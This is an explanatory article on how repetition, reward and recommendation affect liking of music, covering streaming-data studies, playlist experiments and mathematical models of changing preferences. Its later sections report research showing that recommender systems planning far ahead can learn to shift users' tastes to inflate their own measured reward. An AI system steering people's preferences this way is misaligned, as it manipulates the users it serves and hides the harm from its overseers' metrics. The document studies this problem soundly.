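With the reliable app, the errors shrink as she learns what to expect. The fourth song still gives her 8 points of enjoyment, so she can enjoy a song even when the error is small. The other app provides intermittent reward, meaning that only some visits are rewarded. Its errors persist because she can't predict which visits those will be.

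Animals rewarded intermittently typically keep responding longer after the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time. The simple rule in the table doesn't explain this. Under that rule, if both apps stopped offering good songs after the fourth visit, her expectation would be higher for the reliable app at every later visit, so she should give up on that one last.

A better explanation is that intermittent reward makes it hard to tell when something has changed. If an app has only ever played songs a listener likes, three bad ones in a row are a clear sign that something is wrong. But if half its songs are usually bad, she will get three bad ones in a row one time in eight, so she has little reason to leave yet.

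### Posting for likes

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, used a theory of this kind to explain how often people post pictures. They analyzed more than a million posts by over 4,000 users of Instagram and three forums, two about fashion and one about gardening. The reward was "likes" from other users, which are signals of approval rather than ratings of how much someone likes a work.

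In their model, posting again too soon takes effort, but waiting means missing out on likes. A simplified version shows the trade-off. Let τ be the number of days between posts, R the average number of likes per day, and C a number for how much the effort bothers the user. The total cost is then

C/τ + Rτ

which is lowest when τ = √(C/R). If C is 64 and R is 4, she should post every four days. If R rises to 16, she should post every two.

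Instagram users waited about 18% less time between posts, or roughly eight hours less, when a learning model estimated that their recent rate of reward was high. On the forums, the reduction ranged from 8% to 18%. The learning model described about 70% of Instagram users better than a model in which likes made no difference. But people having a productive month might post more often and post better pictures, so these records can't show that the likes caused the posting.

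In one experiment, researchers controlled how many likes people received for posting memes. For 25 minutes, 176 people could post whenever they wanted. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, supposedly from other participants. People waited about 11% longer between posts when they received fewer likes. This is good evidence that approval affects how fast people post, at least over a short session. The experiment measured only posting speed, so it doesn't show whether people came to enjoy making or looking at memes more.

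Viewers and listeners usually get no applause, so their reward has to come from the work itself. Gold and colleagues (2019) showed that music can provide such a reward. People in a brain scanner chose between arbitrary cues, some more likely to lead to consonant music and others to dissonant music. They preferred consonance and learned to choose the cues that were more likely to produce it. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, tracked prediction errors, the differences between the reward people expected and the reward they got. However, the participants were learning how to get music they already liked, which is different from acquiring a new taste.

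### Wanting without liking

If reward makes someone return to an app, she may like it more, or she may only want it more or have formed a habit. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues separated wanting from liking in rats. They measured liking by the rats' facial reactions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the brain's reward pathways stopped eating, but still licked their lips when someone put sugar in their mouths. In another experiment, a drug that boosts dopamine made rats work harder for sugar when they met a cue for it, but they didn't lick their lips more when they tasted it.

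Habit can also keep people consuming something they dislike. Neal and colleagues (2011) gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much when it was stale as when it was fresh, although they knew the stale popcorn tasted worse. When the researchers moved the test to a meeting room, even regular popcorn eaters ate less of the stale popcorn. Being in the cinema had apparently prompted them to eat.

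Wanting and liking may be harder to separate in music. Ferreri and colleagues (2019) found that a drug that raises dopamine increased both the pleasure people got from music and their motivation to hear it, while a drug that blocks dopamine receptors reduced both. If dopamine affected only wanting, the pleasure should have stayed the same. But Ward and colleagues found that people chose songs they were tired of, which suggests that people's choice of music doesn't always match their enjoyment of it. Their study compared songs people already knew, so it doesn't show that reward caused the difference.

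A viewer's ratings and choices would help to distinguish liking from habit. If reinforcement has made her like a series more, she should rate its episodes more highly and choose them over alternatives, even in an unfamiliar setting. If she has formed a habit, she may start the next episode every evening on the same sofa, yet rate it 4 out of 10 and hardly miss it on holiday.

### A signature sound

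Suppose a music producer opens every big chorus with the same rising whoosh. At first, listeners don't know that the whoosh signals a chorus, so a chorus worth 8 points to them comes as a surprise. Once they have learned the connection, they expect the chorus when they hear the whoosh. The chorus then causes little prediction error, and the whoosh causes a positive prediction error instead.

Reinforcement theory predicts that the whoosh will keep people listening, because they have learned that waiting is rewarded. They might sit through a dull verse they would otherwise skip, without liking the verse any more. Evaluative conditioning predicts that they will come to like the whoosh itself, and perhaps new songs that contain it. This conditioning should work best if listeners notice the connection, which is easier with a distinctive sound than with a subtle chord change.

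Both effects depend on good choruses continuing to follow the whoosh. If imitators put it in front of weak choruses half the time, listeners who go by the average will expect only 4 points when they hear it. The liking it gained from good choruses should also fade, as liking did in Hofmann and colleagues' data when items later appeared alone. Listeners might keep waiting for the chorus for some time, though, because when good choruses come only intermittently, it is hard to tell when they have stopped.

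The conditioning experiments above don't test this case directly. They used pens, cartoon creatures, invented groups and letters, and in the pen and Pokémon studies the paired items appeared together, while a musical payoff may come half a minute after its cue. A direct test would play two groups the same sounds and the same choruses equally often. One group would always hear the whoosh just before a good chorus, and the other would hear it at random. Repetition alone could then not explain any difference between the groups. Both groups would rate new songs with and without the whoosh, and the experimenters would separately record how long people listened before skipping. If people listened longer to songs with the whoosh but didn't rate them higher, the formula would have affected their behavior but not their liking.

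## What do streaming and promotion records show about repetition outside the laboratory?

Streaming services record what millions of people play over months. This data could show whether repetition changes taste in ordinary life, but listeners choose most of what they replay. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025) cites early radio research in which people liked familiar music more, and later evidence that streaming users play familiar music more often. As with Zajonc's vegetables, people may have liked the music before they became familiar with it.

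Records can even show a rise in liking that never happened. Suppose 200 people try a new song. Half are keen and play it through 90% of the time, while the other half are lukewarm and play it through 50% of the time. Nobody's opinion changes, and anyone who skips the song once never returns to it. On the first play, 70% of people hear it through. Only 90 keen and 50 lukewarm listeners remain for the second play, and 76% of them hear it through. On the third play, 81% do. Liking seems to grow with exposure only because lukewarm listeners leave faster than keen ones.

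Dropout of this kind can't produce a fall, because the people who stay are the keenest. So a fall at high play counts is better evidence for satiation than a rise at low play counts is for a mere-exposure effect.

### Three studies of Deezer listeners

Researchers at the French streaming service Deezer have looked for the inverted-U in their own records, without asking listeners what they liked. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin traced interest in new songs over repeated plays in *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) and built a model to predict that interest in *Ex2Vec* (2023). In *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025), Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues examined how much weight a recommender should give repeated plays as a sign of interest.

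| Study | Data | What counted as interest | Where interest peaked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Discovery Dynamics* | Over 9 million exposures, 125,000 people, 124 tracks | Hearing at least 30 seconds | 12 exposures |
| *Ex2Vec* | 4.7 million exposures, 52,000 people, 13,700 tracks | Hearing more than 80% of the track | Varied, with no peak among people who repeated tracks least |
| *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback* | 11 million exposures, 40,600 people, 12,500 tracks | Hearing at least 30 seconds | About 10 plays |

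For their 2022 study, Sguerra and colleagues took seven albums released on the same day and kept only listeners who encountered a track 40 times within two months. The same people therefore contribute to every point on the curve, which removes the dropout problem but excludes anyone who tired of a song after five plays. The researchers acknowledge that their listeners were mostly fans.

They fitted the curve

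y = 0.7952 + 0.0048x − 0.0002x²

where x is the number of exposures and y is a hidden level of interest. The bell curve then converts y into the probability that someone hears at least 30 seconds. The peak is at 0.0048/(2 × 0.0002), or 12 exposures. The formula also shows how small the rise is. The probability goes from 78.9% at the second exposure to 79.5% at the twelfth, then falls to 74.8% at the fortieth. The real curve is less symmetrical than the fitted one, so these figures are approximate, but the fall is clearly the larger change.

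A comparison with 30 classic rock albums supports the familiarity explanation. Most listeners presumably knew these songs already, and their interest in them only declined. Listeners aged 21 or under started with less interest in the new songs than older listeners did, but their interest then rose more and fell faster.

Other explanations are possible. People may play a new album in order at first, skipping as they go, and later choose the tracks they want. They would then hear more of each track without liking it any better. The fortieth exposure also comes later than the twelfth, so interest may have fallen partly because newer music had come out.

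In the 2023 study, the researchers sorted listeners' histories with each song into four groups by total exposures, from 5 to 50. At the first exposure, listeners in all four groups heard about 62% of tracks nearly to the end. Interest then rose highest in the group with the most exposures, while in the group with 5 to 16 it only fell. This difference doesn't establish that repetition raised interest, because the total number of exposures is partly a result of interest. A listener who warms to a song for any reason plays it more and ends up in a higher group, so this sorting would produce much the same pattern even if repetition had no effect.

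### How Ex2Vec works

Ex2Vec places each listener and each song at a point in an abstract space. The distance between them stands for how unfamiliar or hard to follow the song is for that listener. Each play brings the song closer, and time moves it away again. In slightly simplified notation, the distance at time t is

D(t) = max(D₀ − λ Σ(t − tⱼ + c)^(−0.5), 0)

D₀ is the distance before any plays, and tⱼ is the time of each past play. The sum is the remaining influence of those plays, which fades quickly at first and then slowly, as in a standard psychological model of memory. The number λ sets how much a play matters to this listener, and c keeps a very recent play from having an enormous effect. The "max" keeps the distance from falling below zero.

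A second equation turns distance into interest:

I = αD + βD² + γ + b

The numbers α, β and γ are the same for everyone, while b adjusts for the listener and song. If α is positive and β is negative, interest, I, is highest at a middle distance, D = −α/(2β). An S-shaped function then converts I into the probability that the listener hears the song nearly to the end.

In this example, α is 4, β is −1, λ and c are 1, γ and b are 0, and time is in days. Interest then peaks at a distance of 2. The table shows a strange song that starts at a distance of 3 and a more familiar one that starts at 2.

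| Past plays | Interest in the strange song | Interest in the familiar song |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| One, just now | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Three: just now, 3 days ago and 8 days ago | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| The same three, after 24 more days without a play | 3.8 | 3.7 |

One play increases a listener's interest in an unfamiliar song but reduces her interest in a familiar one. After three plays she is tired of both, but a break restores most of her interest. The model therefore includes both satiation and recovery, which the laboratory studies of music mostly didn't test.

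Sguerra and colleagues tested the model on a smaller set of 3,600 listeners and 878 songs. It predicted whether a person would hear a song nearly to the end at each exposure, for listener-song pairs it had not seen in training. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on full plays and on skips, was 64.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of the four rival methods, which predicted that people would repeat what they did last time, scored 59.9%.

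This gain doesn't show that the inverted-U is right, because Ex2Vec wasn't compared with a version of itself that used a straight line instead of the curve. It may have done better for other reasons, such as what it learned about individual listeners. Good predictions also don't show that plays cause interest. If people play a song more while their interest is growing for some other reason, recent plays will still help predict the next one.

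### Are repeated plays a reliable sign of interest?

Many recommenders treat each additional play of a song as further evidence that the listener likes it. If interest rises and then falls, the twentieth play may be weaker evidence than the fifth. Sguerra and colleagues therefore estimated how likely people were to keep listening to a song after they had played it a given number of times. They started from five imaginary plays and five imaginary skips, then added the real ones. With 60 real plays and 30 real skips, for example, the estimate would be 65 out of 100.

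The estimates rose until about 10 past plays and then fell. Each estimate included only people who had reached that number of plays, so the rise could come from lukewarm listeners leaving, as in the example of the 200 listeners. People were also especially likely to keep listening when they returned to a song about 24 hours after last playing it.

The researchers then gave more weight to plays in situations where people usually keep listening, and used these weights to train a standard recommender. They tested whether its top ten suggestions for each person included two songs that the person would later play for the first time. It found 2.47% of these songs, compared with 2.39% when it only counted plays. On data from the music site Last.fm, the figure rose from 3.43% with the best existing weighting to 3.51%. These relative gains of 2% to 3% slightly overstate the method's benefit, because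 a different version of it did best on each dataset. Accounting for how repetition usually affects listening seems to improve recommendations a little.

### Radio and playlists

To measure the effect of repetition, researchers need plays that the listener did not choose. Radio listeners don't choose the songs, but Aguiar and Waldfogel (2020), in *Platforms, Power, and Promotion*, point out that programmers pick songs they expect to be popular. A song with heavy airplay might therefore have sold well anyway. The radio studies they cite also measure record sales, which are a poor guide to liking because a listener who often hears her favorite song on the radio may not buy it.

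Spotify's editors choose promising songs, so Aguiar and Waldfogel looked for sudden changes in streams that a song's quality could not explain. Today's Top Hits, the most popular playlist, had 18.5 million followers in 2017. When the editors added a song, its daily streams rose within days by 3.3 for every million streams in the country's yearly total. When they removed it, its daily streams fell by 2.8 per million. Kane Brown's "What Ifs" gained roughly 100,000 daily streams in the United States when it joined the list, and lost about as many when it left four weeks later.

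More than four fifths of the initial gain in plays disappeared within days of the songs' removal from the playlist. If weeks of promotion had made people like the songs much more, they should have kept playing them, so most of the extra plays probably came from people who put the playlist on and heard whatever was there.

The playlist is also a weak test of repetition. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that a typical stay of about 74 days brought a song 19.4 million extra streams, or only about one per follower. Some followers must have heard the song many times, but the average follower had little chance to grow fond of it or sick of it through repetition.

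Promotion has longer-lasting effects on new songs. Every week, Spotify's New Music Friday playlists present 50 new songs in each country, ranked differently from country to country. Aguiar and Waldfogel compared how the same song did in countries where it ranked high and countries where it ranked low. Ranking first instead of fiftieth raised a song's chance of reaching the country's daily top 200 by nearly 50 percentage points. Songs stay on the list for only seven days, but an effect remained 100 days after they first appeared. In *Platform Power Struggle*, Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen used data from 2017 to 2020 and also found that new-music playlists had a large effect on streams.

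These plays came after promotion ended, so they come closer to showing a lasting change in taste, but awareness alone could produce them. A listener who loves a song the first time she hears it may play it for months without needing repeated exposure to like it. Awareness would also explain why the effect faded faster for Today's Top Hits, whose songs many people already knew. Charts and other playlists may also have kept exposing listeners to the successful new songs.

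### Randomized recommendations

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized experiment with 852,937 Spotify users who had never played a podcast there. For two weeks in 2019, each saw a row of ten podcasts on the app's home screen. Half the groups of users got suggestions based on their music listening, and the others got podcasts popular with people of their age, sex and country.

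Personalized suggestions raised the number of podcasts people streamed by 29%. Streams that started elsewhere in the app, such as from a search, rose by 10%, so the suggestions affected more than clicks on the row where they appeared. The increase came from more people trying podcasts, not from heavier listening by those who would have tried one anyway.

The differences between the groups quickly shrank or disappeared after the experiment, which suggests that the recommendations had not created a lasting habit. But Spotify also removed the row and then gave everyone the personalized version in late May, so the groups would have become more alike even if the first group's tastes had changed. The experiment also compared two kinds of recommendation, rather than exposure with no exposure. The row disappeared as soon as someone played a podcast.

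Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, came closer to measuring taste after exposure ended. They recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who knew little electronic music. Participants heard a three-minute mix every weekday for four weeks, with either high or low variety across the sessions. They answered questions about electronic music before and during this period, and again four weeks after it ended.

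The share of people who were fairly open to listening to electronic music rose from 73% to 86% in the high-variety group and from 76% to 82% in the low-variety group. But an indirect test of whether people associated the genre with good or bad things showed no general gain, and the share with a clearly positive association fell from 40% to 26% in the high-variety group. People may become more willing to hear a style without liking it more.

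Every participant heard electronic music, so their openness might have risen without it, perhaps because they answered the same questions six times. About a fifth didn't complete the final questionnaire, and they may have been the ones who liked the music least. The high-variety group opened the playlists behind the mixes more often but tended to rate the sessions lower, so click counts alone would have given a misleading picture of which music people preferred.

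### Popularity without repetition

Promotion also shows people that a song is popular. Listeners can infer this from the playlist title "Today's Top Hits" before they press play. Studying a market where people can see what others chose but have no time to grow used to anything helps separate this influence from repetition.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts created an artificial music market called Music Lab for *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Their 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 unknown songs. Some saw only the names of bands and songs, while others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts.

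In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than they were among people who saw no download counts, and different songs did well in different worlds. The best songs, judged by those people's choices, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. When the researchers listed songs by popularity instead of arranging them at random, success became even more unequal and harder to predict.

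Each person took part only once, so weeks of repetition can't explain these hits. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalyzed the data and concluded that other people's choices affected which songs participants tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after trying it. Popularity can therefore create a hit without changing what anyone likes. If 10,000 people try one song and 1,000 try another, and 20% of listeners love each at first hearing, the first will have 2,000 fans and the second 200.

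In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) ran a similar market with 12,207 participants but reversed the songs' apparent popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. *Popularity or Proximity*, a study of an online music community, found that both a song's total number of "favorites" and the favorites of a user's friends influenced people. Friends' choices had the stronger influence when users could see them.

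### An experiment that would isolate exposure

A streaming service could separate the effect of repetition from the effects of awareness, popularity and prior taste by adapting the two-phase experiment. It would recruit volunteers and choose new songs that none of them had played. For each person, it would randomly assign each song to be played 0, 1, 4, 12 or 40 times over two months, in sessions where the service already picks the next track. The app would hide play counts, chart positions and friends' activity for these songs.

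Listeners could still skip songs, but the researchers should compare songs by the number of plays assigned at random, not the number each person heard through. If they dropped skipped songs, they would again be comparing keen listeners with lukewarm ones. Twelve assigned plays might also lead someone to choose the song another 20 times, and those extra plays would be part of the effect.

After two months, the service would stop recommending any of the songs. Volunteers would rate a short clip of each song without seeing its title or artist, half of them immediately and half a month later. Because everyone would hear the clips, the ratings wouldn't depend on remembering that a song existed. The service would also record which songs people had gone back to on their own. Unlike in the podcast experiment, the service would have to keep withholding the zero-play songs until the final ratings.

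The comparison between 1 play and 12 matters most, because either way the listener has had a chance to discover the song. If she rates songs assigned 12 plays higher, repetition has increased her liking, but if she only plays them more often, they may just come to mind more easily. Lower ratings at 40 plays than at 12 would show satiation, and the later ratings would show whether it had worn off.

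The effect may be small, but a large service could detect it. The researchers would need about 1,600 independent ratings at each of the two frequencies to have an 80% chance of finding a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. The podcast experiment had more than 850,000 participants.

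## What do mathematical models predict when a system chooses what people see?

A recommender that learns from ratings can also change them, because each song it plays may shift the listener's taste. Researchers write each step of this loop as an equation and repeat the calculation many times to predict the long-term result.

Several earlier models predicted that recommendations push people's tastes to extremes, but their equations came with little psychological evidence. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) started from known psychological effects, writing an equation each for mere exposure, conditioning and the way people get used to things. They did not test the equations on data from real users, so their results show only what would follow if the equations were true.

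### Taste as a list of numbers

The model describes a listener's taste by a list of numbers, the preference vector π, and each song by a list of the same length, the item vector v. Suppose there are only two numbers, one for acoustic guitar and one for electronic beats. A listener with π = (0.8, 0.2) likes guitars a lot and beats a little. Song A = (1, 0) is all guitar. Song B = (0, 1.5) is all beats, and strongly so. Apart from random noise, her rating of a song is

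⟨π, v⟩ = π₁v₁ + π₂v₂

so she gives A a rating of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and B a rating of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. The songs' numbers never change, but hers do.

For mere exposure, each showing moves her taste a fixed fraction γ of the way towards the song:

new π = π + γ(v − π)

If γ is 0.1, one showing of B moves her to (0.72, 0.33). Her rating of B rises from 0.30 to about 0.50, but her rating of A falls from 0.80 to 0.72. The predicted fall is odd because mere-exposure experiments don't usually find that hearing one song makes people like another less. But her taste in the equation is a weighted average of what she has heard lately, so a song's share of her listening matters more than its total number of plays, which fits Mrkva and Van Boven's finding about relative frequency.

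The conditioning equation depends on surprise, a version of the reward prediction error. Let r be her rating of the current song and b the average of her past ratings, with recent ones counting more. Then

surprise s = arctan(r − b)

The arctangent limits the effect of very large surprises. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts r from b, which contradicts the paper's own description.) A good surprise moves her towards the song, and a bad one moves her towards its opposite, −v:

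new π = π + γ|s|(v − π) if s is positive

new π = π + γ|s|(−v − π) if s is negative

In the equation, a bad surprise changes taste much more than a good one does when the listener already likes the song. Suppose her taste is (0.9, 0), the song is A, γ is 0.1 and the surprise has size 0.5. A good surprise raises the first number to 0.905, while a bad one lowers it to 0.805, which is 19 times as big a change. The equation assumes that reward changes taste, but the experiments on wanting and liking suggest that reward can change behavior without changing taste.

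In the third equation, for getting used to things, taste drifts back to a personal baseline π* whatever the system shows:

new π = π + γ(π* − π)

### What the simulated users did

Curmei and colleagues generated up to 5,000 random items and compared several ways of choosing among them. A greedy system always shows the item with the highest predicted rating. A uniform system picks at random. A softmax system also picks at random but favors items with high predicted ratings, and a number β sets how strongly. The systems estimated each user's taste from her ratings. Results were much the same when the researchers gave the systems the users' true tastes, so estimation errors don't explain the patterns.

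With mere exposure, greedy selection drew the user's taste to a single item, because showing the item raised its rating and kept it at the top of the list. The system started from a random guess about the user, so which item it settled on could depend partly on chance. Under uniform selection, taste hovered around the average of all the items, and under softmax it kept wandering. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) presents a later model, which similarly predicts that aggressive recommendation narrows what people prefer.

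When the system strongly favored high-scoring items, stronger exposure effects raised engagement, which the researchers measured as the average rating. Such a system keeps shifting the user's tastes in roughly the same direction, so the items it shows next also get higher ratings. Under random selection, the shifts mostly cancel out.

Conditioning made ratings rise and fall in cycles. Under greedy selection, the first good item is a pleasant surprise, so the user likes it more and the system shows it again. Her expectations rise until a rating that noise has made slightly low disappoints her. Her liking then drops sharply, but her expectations fall more slowly, so the next showing disappoints her too. Eventually she has almost no preferences left. Once her expectations have also fallen, another item can surprise her and the cycle starts again.

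Curmei and colleagues found no reports of such cycles in the psychological literature, although the pattern looks a little like a craze followed by boredom. The cycles may come more from the equation's exaggerated response to disappointment than from how people behave. When the model included the drift back to a baseline, tastes stayed closer to where they started but still wandered or cycled.

### Why engagement and diversity can mislead

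A company might judge its recommender by engagement and by the diversity of what people consume. Curmei and colleagues measured diversity by entropy, which is highest when a user consumes every item equally often. If tastes are fixed, softmax gives the most diversity possible for any level of engagement, so no other system can beat it on both.

They then built a system that beats softmax when tastes change. It shows only items that lie in the direction the user's estimated taste has just moved. With fixed tastes, it did worse than softmax. With mere exposure at γ = 0.1, it scored higher on both engagement and diversity because it moved users around the space of items faster.

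Suppose such a system takes a listener from folk to techno to metal over a year. She rates the songs highly at the time, and her history for the year looks varied, although she may have heard little variety in any one week. Her ratings and the variety in her history both increase because the system keeps changing her taste, but nobody could tell that from these two measures alone.

### When showing the less-liked song pays

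The same exposure equation can make it worthwhile to show a song the listener doesn't yet like. If a system shows one song n times in a row, her rating of it becomes

L² − (1 − γ)ⁿ(L² − r₀)

where r₀ is her first rating and L² is the song's squared length, the sum of its squared numbers. For A, L² is 1, and for B it is 2.25. With γ = 0.1, A's rating after n showings is therefore 1 − 0.2 × 0.9ⁿ, and B's is 2.25 − 1.95 × 0.9ⁿ.

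| Showings | Rating of A afterwards | Rating of B afterwards | Total reward from A | Total reward from B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 2.46 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 3.31 | 2.29 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 1.32 | 5.96 | 5.58 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 6.86 | 6.89 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 2.01 | 18.24 | 27.87 |

Each total is the sum of the ratings she gives at each showing. After four showings, B's rating is higher than A's would be after the same number, but B's total is so far behind by then that it takes eight showings to match A's. Over eight showings, every mixture of the two songs has a lower total than showing either one every time.

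A system that maximizes only the next rating shows A. That raises A's rating and lowers B's, so the system keeps showing A and never measures what rating B could have reached. A system that maximizes the total of the next eight or more ratings shows B from the start. If exposure has a weaker effect, the system has to include more future ratings before it chooses B. With γ = 0.01, B needs 73 showings to catch up with A.

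B wins because of its length. In the long run, a song the system keeps showing gets a rating of L², no matter how much the listener liked it at first. If A and B had the same length, A would stay ahead forever. B therefore has to be something like an acquired taste, which she will eventually enjoy more than she could ever enjoy A. The equation doesn't explain why a song would have this property, and a real system could only find out which songs have it by showing them to people who don't yet like them.

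The formula also predicts that more showings will make someone like a song less if her first rating is higher than L². Her rating falls because the equation moves her numbers towards the song's, even if that weakens a strong liking, and not because she gets bored.

### Adding satiation

None of the three equations represents people tiring of a particular song. Curmei and colleagues support the drift back to a baseline partly with experiments in which people enjoyed a song 15 points less on a 100-point scale after a minute than after ten seconds, and in which enjoyment of paintings fell over three short viewings. But the modeled drift is the same whether a song plays forty times or not at all, so those experiments are better evidence for satiation.

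Satiation is easier to model as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a system repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the rewards. The name comes from slot machines. In Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues' *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020), each item has a satiation level S, which starts at zero and changes at every step:

new S = ρ(S + 1) if the system has just shown the item, or ρS if it has not

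ρ is the share of satiation that remains from one step to the next. An item's reward is its fresh value minus λS, where λ is how much satiation bothers the listener. The full model also includes random noise. If ρ is 0.5, an item played at every step has satiation levels of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and so on towards 1, and most of that satiation fades once the item has gone unplayed for a few steps.

If she tires of both songs equally, subtracting this satiation from the ratings in the two-song example lowers both by the same amount, so the comparison between repeating A and repeating B stays the same. The result changes if she tires of B faster.

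| λ for A | λ for B | When repeating B earns more than repeating A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | From 8 showings |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | From 19 showings |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | Never |

In the last row, A's rating settles at 0.80 and B's at 0.75, so looking further ahead no longer helps B.

Even when both songs satiate her equally, satiation can change the best plan, because the system can alternate between them. Without satiation, alternating between A and B for eight steps yields only 4.75, since each song pulls her taste away from the other. If λ is 1 for both songs, alternating yields 2.97, while repeating A yields 0.85 and repeating B yields 0.89. The best schedule depends on whether the effect of exposure, which favors repetition, is stronger than satiation, which favors switching.

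A greedy system can also fail to rest a song when it should. Suppose song X is worth 1.875 when fresh, song Y is worth 1, ρ is 0.5, λ is 1, and tastes are otherwise fixed. Over four steps, a greedy system plays X every time, because X's value never falls below Y's, and earns 5.375. Playing X, X, Y, X earns 5.75, because switching to Y at the third step loses 0.125 but makes X worth 0.5 more at the fourth.

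Leqi and colleagues prove that greedy selection is best when all the items are equally good and people tire of them at the same rate. In that case, it shows the items in rotation. When the items differ in either respect, the system has to plan ahead. If it doesn't know how quickly people tire of each item, their method estimates this by showing each one repeatedly, which means boring some people.

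Other researchers have modeled recovery differently. *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2017) models rewards that fall with frequent use and recover with rest. *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (2021) tracks the time since the system last switched to or away from an item, and rewards can rise and fall with the length of a break. This suits a Christmas song better than steady recovery. The Deezer model Ex2Vec, by Sguerra and colleagues, instead produces the rise and the fall from a single measure of familiarity.

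Satiation also affects the best times to show something. Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues (2025), in *Ads that Stick*, work out when to show a given number of advertisements within a fixed period. In their model, each earlier ad reduces the reward from the current one by an amount that fades with time. This effect, which they call operant conditioning, works like satiation. The best schedule spaces the ads almost evenly if the reduction fades quickly, but puts more of them at the very beginning and the very end if it fades slowly.

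When the effect of each ad fades slowly, total annoyance depends mostly on the sum of the gaps between all pairs of ads, and a larger sum means less annoyance. For four ads over ten days, even spacing gives a sum of about 33 days, while showing two ads at each end gives 40. The second schedule shows two ads at the same moment, which in the model is only slightly worse than showing them a day apart. Real viewers might find it much worse, and the researchers tested their schedules only in calculations.

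### How far ahead the system plans

A system's planning horizon is the number of future steps whose reward it counts. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain why some researchers recommend short horizons to stop systems from influencing people, while others recommend long ones. A system trained over three steps can't learn a way of changing someone's taste that takes ten. A longer horizon also gives the system time to make up for reward it loses while changing someone's taste, as with song B. But a longer horizon can also include later losses that a short one leaves out. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust later recommendations less, so a system that counts only the next click will use it, while one that also counts later clicks may not.

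Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the song B result for a simplified case in which a person's preferences can change only once. If the average long-run reward after the change is higher than the best the system could get without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. The theorem doesn't establish how far ahead is enough, and it assumes the system rates each step by the person's preferences at that step.

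That assumption matters in the two-song example. Scored by the listener's ratings at the time, eight showings of B total 6.89 and eight of A total 6.86. Scored by her original taste, B totals 2.4 and A totals 6.4. Choosing B therefore raises the first total by 0.03 and lowers the second by 4. After eight showings of B, she rates B at 1.41 and A at 0.34. After eight of A, she rates A at 0.91 and B at 0.13. She would approve of either choice afterward because she ends up preferring the song she was shown.

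*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) reports a similar gap in a simulation. A planning system scored 7.49 by the tastes it had produced in its users, but −0.08 by the tastes they had at the start. With a penalty for shifting tastes, it scored 5.28 and 6.21 respectively. The penalty therefore lowered the first score, the one the system would normally have measured, by about 30%.

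A system can act this way without an explicit theory of taste. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a standard method called Q-learning learned to shift simulated users' preferences. Q-learning learns by trial and error how much future reward each action brings. The researchers designed the simulated users to have changeable tastes, so the result shows that such a system can learn to shift preferences but doesn't show how easily real people's tastes change.

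Companies already design recommendations around longer-term behavior. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) compares two ways of recommending podcasts on Spotify, one based on the chance that someone listens immediately and the other on longer-term listening. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a way to predict long-term listening from early signs, so that the system doesn't have to wait months to judge a new show. After a two-month test on hundreds of millions of users, the method went into regular use for podcast recommendations. These systems look for shows that people will keep returning to, and the reward is the same whether a show suits a listener's existing taste or gradually changes it.

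### Tests on real users

Researchers have since tested some of these predictions on people, though the experiments below did not fit Curmei and colleagues' equations directly. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Leqi, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) came close to testing exposure against satiation. Participants read the same 50 comic strips, ten from each of five series, and rated each from 1 to 9. Forty people read the series in rotation, while 38 read all ten strips from one series before starting the next. Satiation predicts higher ratings for rotation, while the exposure equation predicts higher ratings for reading one series at a time.

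Rotation got reliably higher ratings for three of the five series, by 0.29 to 0.57 points. People who read comics less than daily rated every series higher in rotation, by 0.55 to 1.48 points, but daily readers rated every series higher in blocks, by 0.39 to 0.69. Agreement across the five series is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people rated them all, and a group that happened to include generous raters would rate everything higher. Among daily readers, the gap stayed fairly stable during the session, as it would if the groups had differed from the start. Among less frequent readers it grew, which fits satiation better.

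A small music experiment contradicts the exposure equation more directly. In *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences*, Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose an unfamiliar genre to explore, then gave them 120 songs in six batches. Six people got songs from the new genre immediately, and fifteen moved towards it in small steps from music they already liked. By the end, the first group rated their affinity for the genre at 1.94 out of 7, and the second rated theirs at 4.87.

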